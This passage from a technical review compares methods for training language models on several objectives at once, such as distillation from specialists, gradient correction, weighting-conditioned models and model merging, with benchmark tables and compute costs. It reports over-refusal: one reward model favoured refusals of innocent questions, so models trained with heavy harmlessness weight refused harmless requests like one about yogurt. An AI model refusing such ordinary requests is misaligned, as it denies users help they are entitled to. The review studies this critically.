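With small teachers, MOPD and training on transcripts taught the agent tasks about equally well. With large teachers, training on transcripts taught them much better but reduced performance elsewhere far more. The large teachers produced the same pattern on a second group of tasks, where scores fell 9.2 points with transcripts and 2.3 with MOPD.

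This may be the best reason to let a student write its own answers. Training on its own text changes the probabilities of things it might already say, whereas training on a transcript can push it towards text it would almost never produce. The experiment taught skills to one small student, so it is still unclear whether a safety specialist would show the same benefit.

### The full bill

Reports of MOPD's efficiency often leave out the training of the specialists. Ma and colleagues describe MOPD as more efficient than joint training because the student needed about 25,000 to 30,000 examples to level off in instruction following and software, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. The student's count excludes the reinforcement learning that every specialist had already been through.

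Kim and colleagues used about 2.3 billion tokens to train their five specialists. Distillation used 12,800 answers of at most 16,384 tokens each, or no more than 210 million tokens in total. The specialists therefore accounted for at least nine-tenths of the tokens, but this is only a rough guide to compute, because generating a token takes more compute than reading one.

The distillation run can be short. Chang and colleagues used 89 H200 GPU hours for 50 updates, compared with 296 for the released *Open-MOPD* code. Liang and colleagues used 550 H100 GPU hours, plus 35 for the final updates. Neither group's figures include training the specialists.

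At two bytes per parameter, each of Upstage's twelve specialist teachers takes about 500 gigabytes of memory, so the full set takes about six terabytes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes keeping all twelve in ordinary memory and loading one at a time onto dedicated GPUs. Upstage groups answers by specialist to avoid swapping models too often. Adding teachers doesn't increase the computation for scoring, because only one teacher scores each answer.

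Sending the teacher's probabilities to the student also requires moving a lot of data. With a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, the full set of probabilities for one small batch takes about 26 gigabytes. At each position, Upstage instead sends the 4,096 numbers that the teacher's last layer uses to compute those probabilities, which is 48 times less data.

The student is fairly easy to update. A developer with a better coding specialist can keep the other specialists unchanged, but has to repeat the distillation.

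### Specialists in safety and following instructions

Instruction following is the objective closest to alignment that researchers have tested properly, and it transfers well. MiMo-V2-Flash kept 84% of its specialist's improvement on IFBench. MOPD brought Ma and colleagues' smaller student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, within two points of its instruction-following specialist, and Liang and colleagues' full recipe also brought their student within two points. With iterative merging, Kim and colleagues' student scored 1.6 points below its specialist on IFBench at four billion parameters and 3.5 points below at 1.7 billion.

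There is much less evidence about safety. Solar Open 2 had specialists in safety and abstention, but Upstage's main benchmarks include no safety test. In a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, Solar Open 2 won 44.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 26.6%. Its widest leads were in alignment, honesty and safety, which Upstage attributes to better knowledge of Korean norms. Without scores for the safety specialist or for the model before distillation, the comparison can't show how much of that specialist's behaviour the student learned.

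MOPD also has no direct way to balance two objectives on the same prompt. *MOPD-Router* notes that most versions choose one specialist according to the prompt's domain label. That works for coding and mathematics, whose objectives seldom conflict. For a question like the one about which animals to hunt for fun, a human-preference specialist might list some animals while a safety specialist refused. The student would learn from whichever specialist received the prompt, so the rule for assigning prompts would determine the trade-off. Users cannot adjust the balance afterwards, and a developer who wanted a different one would have to reassign the prompts and distil again.

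## One model trained on every weighting

In joint training, unlike multi-teacher distillation, the model can learn from every objective on the same prompt. If it also takes the weighting as an input, one training run can serve every user. But the objectives then compete for the same parameters. Researchers have tried to reduce this competition by correcting updates that improve one objective but worsen another, and by choosing more carefully which weightings the model trains on.

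### Correcting conflicting gradients

The gradients of two objectives can conflict, as those for safety and general ability can. When they do, a training step based on their weighted average may make one objective worse, even if a different step would have improved both.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for the helpfulness loss and (−1, 1) for the harmlessness loss. The table shows how three possible updates change each loss, per unit of step size.

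| Update that training subtracts | Vector | Helpfulness loss | Harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | (1.5, 1) | −7 | +0.5 |
| Average with a correction | (0.99, 1.51) | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| Shortest combination | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The last row comes from an older technique, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). It finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which here is 20% of the helpfulness gradient plus 80% of the harmlessness gradient. A small step against this vector lowers both losses. If the vector has length zero, no small step can improve every objective at once, and the method stops.

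MGDA tends to favour the objective with the smallest gradient, which may be the one the model has almost finished learning. In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) try to fix this by dividing each gradient by its objective's current loss before calculating the objectives' weights, then applying those weights to the original gradients. An objective with a high loss and a small gradient is probably far from its optimum, so it gets more weight. On a toy problem where two very different losses had the same minimum, their method reached it in 265 steps and equal weights took 1,201, while standard MGDA got stuck.

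With this change, the method no longer guarantees a step that improves every objective, although the paper describes it as finding one. If the helpfulness loss in the example is 4 and the harmlessness loss is 1, the proportions become 60% and 40% and the update is about (2, 1). The harmlessness loss then rises by 1, twice as much as with equal weights.

The gains on real models were small. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B with a separate DPO loss for each of four objectives: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. Wins minus losses rose by 2.3 percentage points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen, relative to the starting models. Compared with weighting the four DPO losses equally, the method gained only 0.3 to 1.4 points on each objective. The four objectives overlap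 a lot, and the team expects a larger benefit when objectives clash directly. The method also produces a single compromise without letting the user specify a weighting.

### Keeping the correction in line with the weighting

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the user's weighting and correct the update around it. Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted average gradient $g_0$ and adds a correction of limited length:

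$$G = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert\, u$$

The vector $u$ is a unit-length combination of the objectives' gradients that favours the objective that would otherwise improve least. The constant $c$, which is below one, limits the size of the correction. In the middle row of the table, $c = 0.4$ and the correction points along the harmlessness gradient alone, because harmlessness is the objective the average step would damage.

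When the weights are very unequal, the correction can end up protecting the objective that the user cares about least. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, and the correction takes 69% of its direction from the first objective. RACO therefore caps each objective's share at the user's weight, which cuts the 69% to 5%. The losses after 100 steps were:

| Training method | Low-priority objective | High-priority objective | Weighted loss |
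|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum alone | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| With the correction | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| With the capped correction | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The cap brings the result closer to what the user asked for. But the plain weighted sum did best on the user's own measure, so the cap mainly reduced the damage to the low-priority objective.

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO approaches points where the weighted loss is flat. Ordinary training on the weighted loss also settles at such points. RACO's correction changes the path training takes and may lead a large network to a different flat point, but the target is the same as in DPO loss weighting.

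RACO looked better in experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to write summaries that were both good and short, and in 60% of the training pairs the better summary was the longer one. With unequal weights, DPO loss weighting generally improved the favoured objective and made the other worse, while RACO improved both. These results measure how strongly the model preferred the right summary in held-out pairs, which is less convincing than testing the summaries it writes. On safety questions, with GPT-5.1 as judge, RACO won most of its comparisons in most settings but fewer than half in some. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge prioritizing harmlessness, since RACO sometimes gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

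RACO still needs a new training run for every weighting. Its experiments used values of $c$ from 0.4 to 0.8 for different models, so a developer might also need some trial runs to choose $c$.

### Where the weighting enters the model

Conditioned models reduce the number of runs to one. Three methods from 2024 put the weighting in different places.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fine-tunes a model on answers labeled with their reward scores, so the model learns what an answer with given scores looks like. Developers then convert a user's weighting into target scores and put those in the prompt. This avoids most of the difficulty of reinforcement learning, but developers have to know the range of each reward.

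Conditional Language Policy trains several copies of some of the model's parameters and combines them in proportions that depend on the weighting. Its developers also tried writing the weighting in the prompt, but found that version sensitive to which weightings were used in training.

Panacea puts the weighting inside an adapter. The adapter is a sum of simple pieces, as in the singular value decomposition that HoE uses, and each piece has a number that sets its strength. Most of these numbers are the same for every user. Each objective also has a piece of its own, whose strength is the objective's weight multiplied by a learned scale:

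$$\Delta W = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r,\; s\,w_1, \dots, s\,w_n)\,V^\top$$

Changing the weighting changes $n$ numbers in each layer, and the rest of the adapter stays as it was.

These methods all fix the training weightings in advance. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly near equal weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but shrank the front for humour and helpfulness. Training near the extremes restored it. A developer can't easily know beforehand which weightings a new pair of objectives will need.

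### MAESTRO: practising where the model does worst

MAESTRO, the conditioned model that Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, makes this choice during training. Its prompt gives the weighting, then a short description of each objective. The weightings are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random numbers that sum to one. With two objectives, the setting $\alpha = (1, 1)$ makes every weighting equally likely, (5, 5) concentrates them near the middle, and (0.5, 0.5) makes the extremes more likely.

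An adversary adjusts $\alpha$ to make the task harder:

$$\max_\theta\, \min_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average weighted reward when the prompt asks for weighting $\mathbf{w}$. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw eight weightings, have the model answer a prompt under each, and score the answers on every objective.
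2. Change $\alpha$ so that weightings with low scores come up more often.
3. Draw weightings for 64 prompts from the new distribution, and update the model with PPO on the weighted reward.

In the second step, the adversary uses each answer's approximate rank within the batch instead of its raw reward, because an objective with larger rewards would otherwise dominate.

Training on a fixed distribution can produce a model that performs poorly on rare weightings. Suppose one model scores 1.2 on 90% of weightings and 0.3 on the rest, while another scores 1.0 and 0.5. Ordinary training would select the first because its average is higher, 1.11 against 0.95. Training against an adversary that concentrated on the difficult 10% would select the second.

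However, a low score doesn't always mean that the model needs more practice. In the earlier example with made-up models A and B, the best possible weighted sum was 9 when only helpfulness counted and 8 when only harmlessness did, but about 5.2 when the two counted about equally. Even a perfect model would score lowest near equal weights, so the adversary would keep choosing those weightings. Measuring how far the model falls short of the best achievable score would be better, but finding that score would take a separate model for each weighting.

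### Fronts and GPU hours

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on LLaMA-2-7B with answers of up to 128 tokens. The table gives results for the BeaverTails prompts. The training times (on an A100) and the scores in the last column are for harmlessness and helpfulness. Each score is the method's weighted reward at the weighting where it did worst.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Reward at worst weighting |
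|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, eleven models | 101.94 | not given | not given | not given |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO had the best scores and took less than half as long as any other method. The paper compares it with MORLHF by plotting fronts instead of reporting hypervolumes, and MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded MORLHF's. MORLHF took about 9.3 GPU hours to train a model for one weighting, and MAESTRO learned the whole range of weightings in roughly the same time.

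The adversary accounts for some of MAESTRO's performance. When the team replaced it with each of three fixed distributions, MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs of objectives. The distribution concentrated near equal weights was the best of the three when the pair was harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst when it was humour and helpfulness.

The descriptions in the prompt also helped, as the front covered less of the extremes without them. The description of humour includes the instruction to "keep it brief and casual", and the humour reward model gives such answers higher scores, so the model had a hint in the prompt about how to score well.

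MAESTRO did less well on Reddit summaries. Its hypervolume was 1.478, practically the same as 1.470 for Bone Soups, and Bone Soups did better at its worst weighting. The two reward models for this task, one for summary quality and one for faithfulness, ordered pairs of answers the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figure was 26%. With less conflict between the objectives, there was less of a trade-off for any method to learn. (The comparison also left out Bone Soups' extrapolation step, which might have improved its results.)

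The team rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while RiC fell far behind. The rescoring also revealed that one of the original reward models gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions. On Anthropic's prompts, this led models with a high weight on harmlessness to refuse such questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. Every method learned to do this, and a better way of handling weightings wouldn't have prevented it.

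The main reason for caution is that the base model, LLaMA-2-7B, dates from 2023. Much newer models follow written instructions far better before this kind of training begins, which could make a weighting in the prompt more effective or leave less for the adversary to improve.

### LambdaMix: adapters that learn together

LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras introduced in November 2026, is a hybrid of joint and modular training. It has one adapter for each objective, like a soup, but trains them all in the same run. For a weighting $\mathbf{w}$, the weights of each adapted layer are

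$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + s\sum_i w_i\, B_i A_i$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen matrix, $B_i A_i$ is the adapter for objective $i$, and $s$ is a fixed scale. The formula is almost the same as for merging adapters after training. The difference is that LambdaMix also uses the mixture during training:

1. Choose a weighting and mix the adapters accordingly. Training starts at equal weights and gradually includes more extreme ones.
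2. Have the mixed model write eight answers to each prompt, and score them on every objective.
3. Put each objective's scores on a common scale within the group of eight, then combine them using the same weighting.
4. Update the adapters so that answers with above-average combined scores become more likely.

Comparing answers to the same prompt in this way is called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Rescaling matters because raw scores can override the user's weighting. Suppose three answers score 2, 4 and 6 on helpfulness and 10, 0 and −10 on harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the raw weighted sums are 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8, so the least helpful answer scores highest. After rescaling, the sums are −0.6, 0 and 0.6, so the most helpful answer scores highest.

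Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on four much newer models than LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows hypervolumes for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Base model | LambdaMix | Prompt-conditioned | HoE | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.7625 | 0.4402 | 0.7844 | 0.6239 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7913 | 0.7466 | 0.7580 | 0.7373 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8735 | 0.7760 | 0.7602 | 0.7426 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8547 | 0.7962 | 0.7657 | 0.7479 |

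LambdaMix led on all three Qwen models. On Qwen3.5-9B, some LambdaMix setting beat every setting of every other method on both objectives at once. HoE beat LambdaMix on Olmo, both on this task and on a second one that combined mathematics with instructions about format and length. The abstract's claim that LambdaMix beat all the conditioned and merging methods on all four models is true only because the paper classes HoE as a routing method.

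HoE may lead on Olmo because it had more training. LambdaMix learned from 32,000 answers in one run, while the soup used 64,000 and HoE used 96,000, since HoE trains two specialists and then its routers. Olmo also started from a much lower hypervolume than the Qwen models (0.37 compared with 0.62 to 0.70), so it may have had more to gain from the extra training. The paper's efficiency figures are in answers and stored parameters, not GPU hours, so they aren't directly comparable with those for MAESTRO.

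On a third task, the models rewrote online comments to hide clues about the author while keeping the wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, the standard version of LambdaMix scored 0.3858, below HoE at 0.4293 and the soup at 0.4193. Without the rescaling step, LambdaMix scored 0.4378, the highest score. Rescaling helped all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, two of the four on mathematics, and neither of the two tested on rewriting, so a developer would have to try LambdaMix with and without it.

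### Varying the mixture and the rewards together

Karouzos and Aletras also trained versions of LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B that kept the adapter mixture, the reward weights or both fixed at 50–50. They then tested every version with eleven mixtures. The last two columns give the difference between the highest and lowest average scores.

| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
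|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.8735 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The model is adjustable because the mixture and the reward weights vary together. Varying only the mixture would train every mixture toward the same balance, and varying only the reward weights would leave the model without information about which balance a given answer should have.

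The version that varied nothing had a hypervolume of 0.8203, well above the prompt-conditioned model's 0.7760. So nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over that model doesn't come from learning different weightings, and may come from having two adapters instead of one. A single model that does well on both objectives can score a high hypervolume even if users can hardly adjust it.

### How closely the models follow a weighting

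A user who raises the weight on an objective expects the score on it to rise. Karouzos and Aletras tested this by changing the weighting in ten equal steps and counting how often an objective's average score fell as its weight increased. With two objectives, there are 20 chances for this to happen. The results for helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B were:

| Method | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness | Falls out of 20 |
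|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Soup | 0.51 | 0.73 | 4 |
| Prompt-conditioned | 0.30 | 0.38 | 5 |
| HoE | 0.82 | 0.74 | 8 |
| Panacea | 0.16 | 0.12 | 10 |
| PRISM | 0.09 | 0.08 | 12 |

A model that ignored the weighting would move in the wrong direction about half the time, so Panacea and PRISM seem to have learned almost nothing about it. But the team tested its own adaptations of both, trained for a fixed 500 updates, and the originals may respond better. The prompt-conditioned model also had less help than MAESTRO, because its prompt named the objectives with labels such as "pku_helpfulness" without explaining them. Lee and colleagues found that explanations improve the front. Nobody has compared MAESTRO and LambdaMix directly.

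Even when average scores follow the weights, individual answers may not. One test prompt asked about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, LambdaMix declined and offered ethical strategies instead. With equal weights, it explained how sellers create a sense of scarcity, and with all the weight on helpfulness, it explained misleading price comparisons. The harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8, although the weight on harmlessness fell each time.

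Shifting all the weight from mathematical accuracy to following instructions lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 95.3% to 47.0%. Both were training objectives, so this is a trade-off between them. The fall may overstate the loss of mathematical ability, because the scorer accepted an answer only inside a particular pair of tags, and some instructions, such as writing the whole response in another format, made that difficult. The main results in all four papers cover only the objectives used in training, so they provide no evidence that joint training reduces the alignment tax.

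### Adding or replacing an objective

Improving one reward model means repeating the whole MAESTRO or LambdaMix run, whereas a soup needs only one new specialist. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, repeating the run would have taken no more compute than training a specialist, because the MAESTRO run was slightly shorter. That comparison covers only two objectives, however, and a model with ten might need a much longer run.

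Retraining could also change how the model behaves on the other objectives, and the developer needs all the reward models available at once.

Developers can't treat LambdaMix's adapters as separate components. Whenever the mixture includes both adapters, both learn from the combined score, so the harmlessness adapter has also learned about helpfulness. Each has also adapted to the other, so a developer who replaced one would be pairing the remaining adapter with one it had never trained with. Karouzos and Aletras tested only two objectives per task and leave larger numbers to future work.

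A model trained with MAESTRO may sometimes be able to handle a new objective with only a change of prompt. Lee and colleagues gave a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness the prompt for humour and helpfulness, and also tested the reverse. Without retraining, the models covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the base model did with the same prompts. They seem to have learned something general about following a weighting. But both pairs included helpfulness, so only one of the two objectives was new to each model.

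## Separate and joint training compared on quality and cost

Three teams have designed studies to compare merging specialist models with training one model on the pooled data. Merging did better in two of the studies, which used language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while joint training did far better in the third, which used a much smaller model. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team set up its comparison.

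### Safety in six languages

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) started from Aya 23, an open multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one model on general instructions, another on safety examples, and a third on a mixture with 15% safety data. They then merged the general and safety models in four ways and compared the merged models with the one trained on the mixture. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they measured how much less often each model gave harmful answers than Aya 23, and how often its answers to ordinary prompts beat Aya 23's. The scores are averages over English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian.

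| Model | Harm reduction, supervised | Win rate, supervised | Harm reduction, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Mixture with 15% safety data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Plain averaging | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

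SLERP, which moves along an arc between two sets of weights, was the only merge that beat the mixture on both measures with both kinds of training. (DARE-TIES randomly drops some of the weight changes before applying TIES.)

The mixture was a weak baseline, though. With DPO, the model trained only on safety data did better on both measures, so a larger share of safety data would probably have improved the mixture. The team searched for good proportions for every merge but used only one proportion of data for the baseline. After supervised fine-tuning, SLERP's average lead in safety came entirely from Hindi and French, and the mixture reduced harm more in the other four languages.

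Aakanksha and colleagues also tried training further after a merge. Merging first and then running DPO reduced harm by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% when DPO came before the merge, but the win rate was 74.0% instead of 78.0%.

### Twelve merges against three mixtures

A larger comparison came from Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, a different paper with the same main title. They used ten preference datasets, which they sorted into five groups by what the annotators had judged:

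- **Helpfulness:** HelpSteer, Py-DPO, Distilabel-Orca and Distilabel-Capybara.
- **Harmlessness:** UltraSafety.
- **Honesty:** Truthy-DPO and GRATH.
- **Helpfulness and honesty:** UltraFeedback.
- **Helpfulness and harmlessness:** PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar.

The study that introduced RESM used DPO to train one specialist on each of five groups of data, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and again from Mistral-7B-Instruct. It then merged the five specialists with each of 13 methods, RESM and 12 existing ones. For joint training, it pooled the data in three ways: setting the proportions by rule of thumb, selecting examples with the reward model ArmoRM, and limiting conflict between datasets with Hummer.

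The table shows selected results. SALAD-Bench tests whether answers are safe, and OR-Bench tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Higher scores are better on both. The overall gain is the average percentage improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where harmlessness is the average of the two test scores.

| Method | Helpfulness, Llama | Honesty, Llama | SALAD-Bench, Llama | OR-Bench, Llama | Overall gain, Llama | Overall gain, Mistral |
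|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | | |
| Mixture, rule of thumb | 59.7 | 54.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 | 3.85% | 0.18% |
| Mixture, Hummer | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Plain averaging | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.39% | 0.04% |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.49% | 0.99% |
| DELLA-TIES | 58.0 | 54.0 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 11.10% | 0.69% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.00% | 2.45% |
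| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 14.97% | 3.36% |

The best merges beat the best mixture, Hummer, on both Llama and Mistral, but most merges didn't. Only three of the 12 existing merging methods had a larger overall gain than Hummer on Llama, and only three did on Mistral, two of them by 0.05 points or less. The paper may slightly overstate Hummer's gain on Llama, because Hummer's published harmlessness average is about two points higher than its scores on the two tests imply. Correcting this would put half of the existing merging methods ahead of Hummer on Llama.

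On Llama, the merges led in harmlessness only because they refused fewer harmless requests. RESM and TSVM were both less safe than the starting model on SALAD-Bench, while Hummer was safer. A developer who cared most about avoiding harmful answers would therefore have chosen Hummer, the mixture. On Mistral, RESM did better than Hummer on both tests.

### Which merges win

Yang and colleagues explain the ranking by how each method handles conflicts. Plain averaging ignores them. DARE and DELLA drop some of the weight changes at random, and their results were erratic. DELLA-TIES beat DARE-TIES by 6 points on Llama but lost to it by 0.9 points on Mistral. Dropping individual weight changes can also damage patterns that run across a whole weight matrix.

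TSVM and RESM preserve those patterns by splitting each weight change into simple pieces with singular value decomposition, as HoE does. TSVM keeps the largest pieces from each specialist and makes their directions perpendicular across specialists before adding them, so that they interfere less. RESM makes two changes to this. It gives each specialist a share in each layer according to the size of its unusually large weight changes, and it varies how many pieces it keeps:

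$$k = d\,(0.2 + 0.6\,\Omega)$$

Here $d$ is the size of the layer's weight matrix, and $\Omega$ is the fraction of weight changes smaller than 0.1. But DPO used learning rates of at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for one pass through the data, so hardly any weight could have moved by as much as 0.1. If the formula uses the raw changes, it keeps about 80% of the pieces in every layer and doesn't adapt. Removing this part lowered the overall gain on Llama from 14.97% to 13.71%, so it helped, but perhaps only by keeping a better fixed number of pieces. RESM's two-point lead over TSVM on honesty is a difference of ten answers out of 500.

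The team tried several DPO settings and reported the best specialists, but doesn't describe using a separate set of questions to choose them. This could have made the merges look better than they are.

Yang and colleagues distinguish their subject from the alignment tax because they trained models that were already aligned and studied conflicts between objectives. However, seven of the eight tests in their helpfulness score measure mathematics, science, general knowledge or coding, so the score is a reasonable check for a further tax. It shows none on average, as Llama's score rose by 0.8 points with RESM and 1.6 with Hummer, and Mistral's rose by 1.5 and 0.8 respectively. Some of the training data covered these skills, though, and they did not measure calibration.

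### A small model where joint training won

Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, found the opposite with Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya reads the text and the options once and gives each option a probability, without writing anything.

The team first fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 synthetic examples. Four specialists trained on the same examples plus 443 or 761 more, to add one skill each:

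- choosing by an option's description when its name is misleading
- sorting requests to a personnel department
- ignoring instructions planted in the text
- coping with long stretches of filler

The joint model trained on all 5,544 examples. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement over the plain fine-tuned model each method kept, averaged over the four skills. The plain model's calibration error was 4.0%.

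| Method | Improvement kept | Change in general accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, first run | 120% | +0.3 points | 5.0% |
| Joint training, second run | 116% | +0.9 points | 1.4% |
| TIES, usual setting | 64% | +1.5 points | 3.2% |
| TIES, best setting on the test questions | 76% | +1.1 points | 4.0% |
| Plain averaging | 52% | +1.7 points | 2.6% |
| Adding the full weight changes | 42% | −9.0 points | 10.3% |
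| Combining the models' predictions | 26–54% | +1.3 to +2.4 points | 1.5–4.4% |

The joint model could keep more than 100% of a specialist's improvement because it learned from every specialist's examples, while each specialist had only its own. The percentages for two of the skills rest on small differences. The specialist for planted instructions answered only nine more of 106 questions correctly than the plain model, and the personnel specialist answered 18 more of 273. But joint training was also clearly better on the skill with the largest improvement, where training on misleading option names raised accuracy from 32.7% to 82.3%. The joint model kept all of that improvement, and plain averaging kept half.

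Averaging four specialists applies only a quarter of each one's change. Doubling that strength kept 75% of the improvement, but adding the full changes damaged the model's general accuracy and calibration. One likely reason is that most of each change was noise. When Khan and colleagues repeated the training for misleading names with different random seeds, they estimated that only about 3% of the squared length of the change came from the new examples. The rest differed from run to run, so adding several specialists at full strength also adds all their noise. Dropping changes at random with DARE didn't help.

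### Why the results differ

The skills in the Laya experiment don't conflict. A model can ignore misleading names and also sort personnel requests, so pooling the data should work well. Yang and colleagues, however, found that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weakened each other.

Pooling was also easier for Laya. The examples had the same format and generator, so the team could use them all without choosing proportions. The ten preference datasets differed in content and in who had judged them, and the choice of mixture mattered a lot, as Hummer's large lead over the rule of thumb shows.

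The two teams also measure success differently. Khan and colleagues measure how much of the specialists' improvement the merged model keeps, while Yang and colleagues compare the merged model with the starting model. A merged model can lose much of what its specialists learned and still score well on the second measure.

Tuning affects how much to trust each result. Khan and colleagues report that they chose the best TIES setting using the test questions. Even with this advantage, TIES kept 76%, far less than joint training with its ordinary settings. The Laya study is therefore the cleaner experiment, but its model and tasks are very different from those of a chat assistant. In Ma and colleagues' comparison on a much larger language model, joint training kept only slightly more of the specialists' improvement than adding their weight changes did, so the gap can be small when both methods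 work well.

### Command A: merging in a released model

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a model with 111 billion parameters that the company built for businesses by merging specialists twice:

1. Fine-tune a base model to follow instructions.
2. Train six copies on examples, one each for code, safety, answering from documents, mathematics, other languages, and general work with long texts.
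3. Average the six models' weights.
4. Train six more specialists from the merged model, using whatever suits each domain, such as automatic checks for code and human comparisons for safety.
5. Average the weights again.
6. Train the merged model further on human preferences.

Cohere chose each specialist's share of the merged model by hand, raising it when the merged model was weak in that specialist's domain. This usually helped that domain, but the harm to other domains was hard to predict. SLERP and other more complex merging methods did not significantly improve on plain averaging.

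That seems to contradict the 2025 benchmark, where plain averaging did much worse than the best methods. One explanation is that Cohere could change the specialists as well as the merging method. Keeping the specialists compatible mattered more than making each one as good as possible. The team left out one specialist at a time to find which ones were damaging the others, then added a little data from other domains to each specialist's training and made the style and formatting of shared data more consistent.

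The last step in training Command A is joint training, which Cohere needed partly to repair problems that merging had caused. Replacing one of the early specialist models would mean repeating most of the later steps. Cohere's main benchmarks compare Command A with other companies' models, so they don't show whether joint training from the start would have worked better.

Cohere merged models largely for organisational reasons. Separate teams could work at the same time, each with its own data, settings and training method. The company tracked about 500 measures of performance, and found that merging took little compute but testing each merged model was a serious bottleneck.

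### The cost of a whole front

The cost of covering a range of trade-offs depends on the number of objectives, $M$, and the number of weightings, $N$. MORLHF and MODPO need a training run for every weighting. A soup needs one for every objective, and a conditioned model needs one in total:

$$C_{\text{MORLHF}} = N c_{\text{RL}}, \qquad C_{\text{MODPO}} = N c_{\text{DPO}}, \qquad C_{\text{soup}} = M c_{\text{specialist}}, \qquad C_{\text{conditioned}} = c_{\text{conditioned}}$$

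Each $c$ is the compute used by one training run. Zhou and colleagues measured 4.0 GPU hours for a MODPO run and 13.8 for a MORLHF run in their safety experiment. Eleven weightings of two objectives therefore take 44 GPU hours with MODPO and about 152 with MORLHF.

A soup of two specialists trained with reinforcement learning costs 27.6 GPU hours, however many weightings users want. MODPO costs the same as the soup when

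$$N = \frac{M c_{\text{RL}}}{c_{\text{DPO}}} = \frac{2 \times 13.8}{4.0} = 6.9$$

MODPO takes fewer hours than the soup for up to six weightings, but more from seven onward. With the hours for long-form question answering, 9.4 and 34.0, the soup takes fewer hours starting at eight weightings.

This calculation assumes that training a specialist on one reward takes as long as a MORLHF run on two, and that run length doesn't depend on the weighting. It also leaves out the reward models, including the ones that supply MODPO's margins. Counting the margin models might not raise MODPO's total, because the harmlessness margin model in the safety experiment also served as the finished model for a helpfulness weight of zero, so training it replaced one of the eleven runs.

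The next table extends the calculation to three objectives, keeping steps of 0.1 between weightings. It also includes a soup of specialists trained with DPO, at the same 4.0 hours per run. MODPO beat a similar soup on quality in Zhou and colleagues' tests. For the conditioned model, the table assumes one reinforcement learning run of ordinary length, which is roughly what MAESTRO needed for two objectives.

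| Method | Two objectives, 11 weightings | Three objectives, 66 weightings | Extra cost of the third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 151.8 GPU hours | 910.8 | 759.0 |
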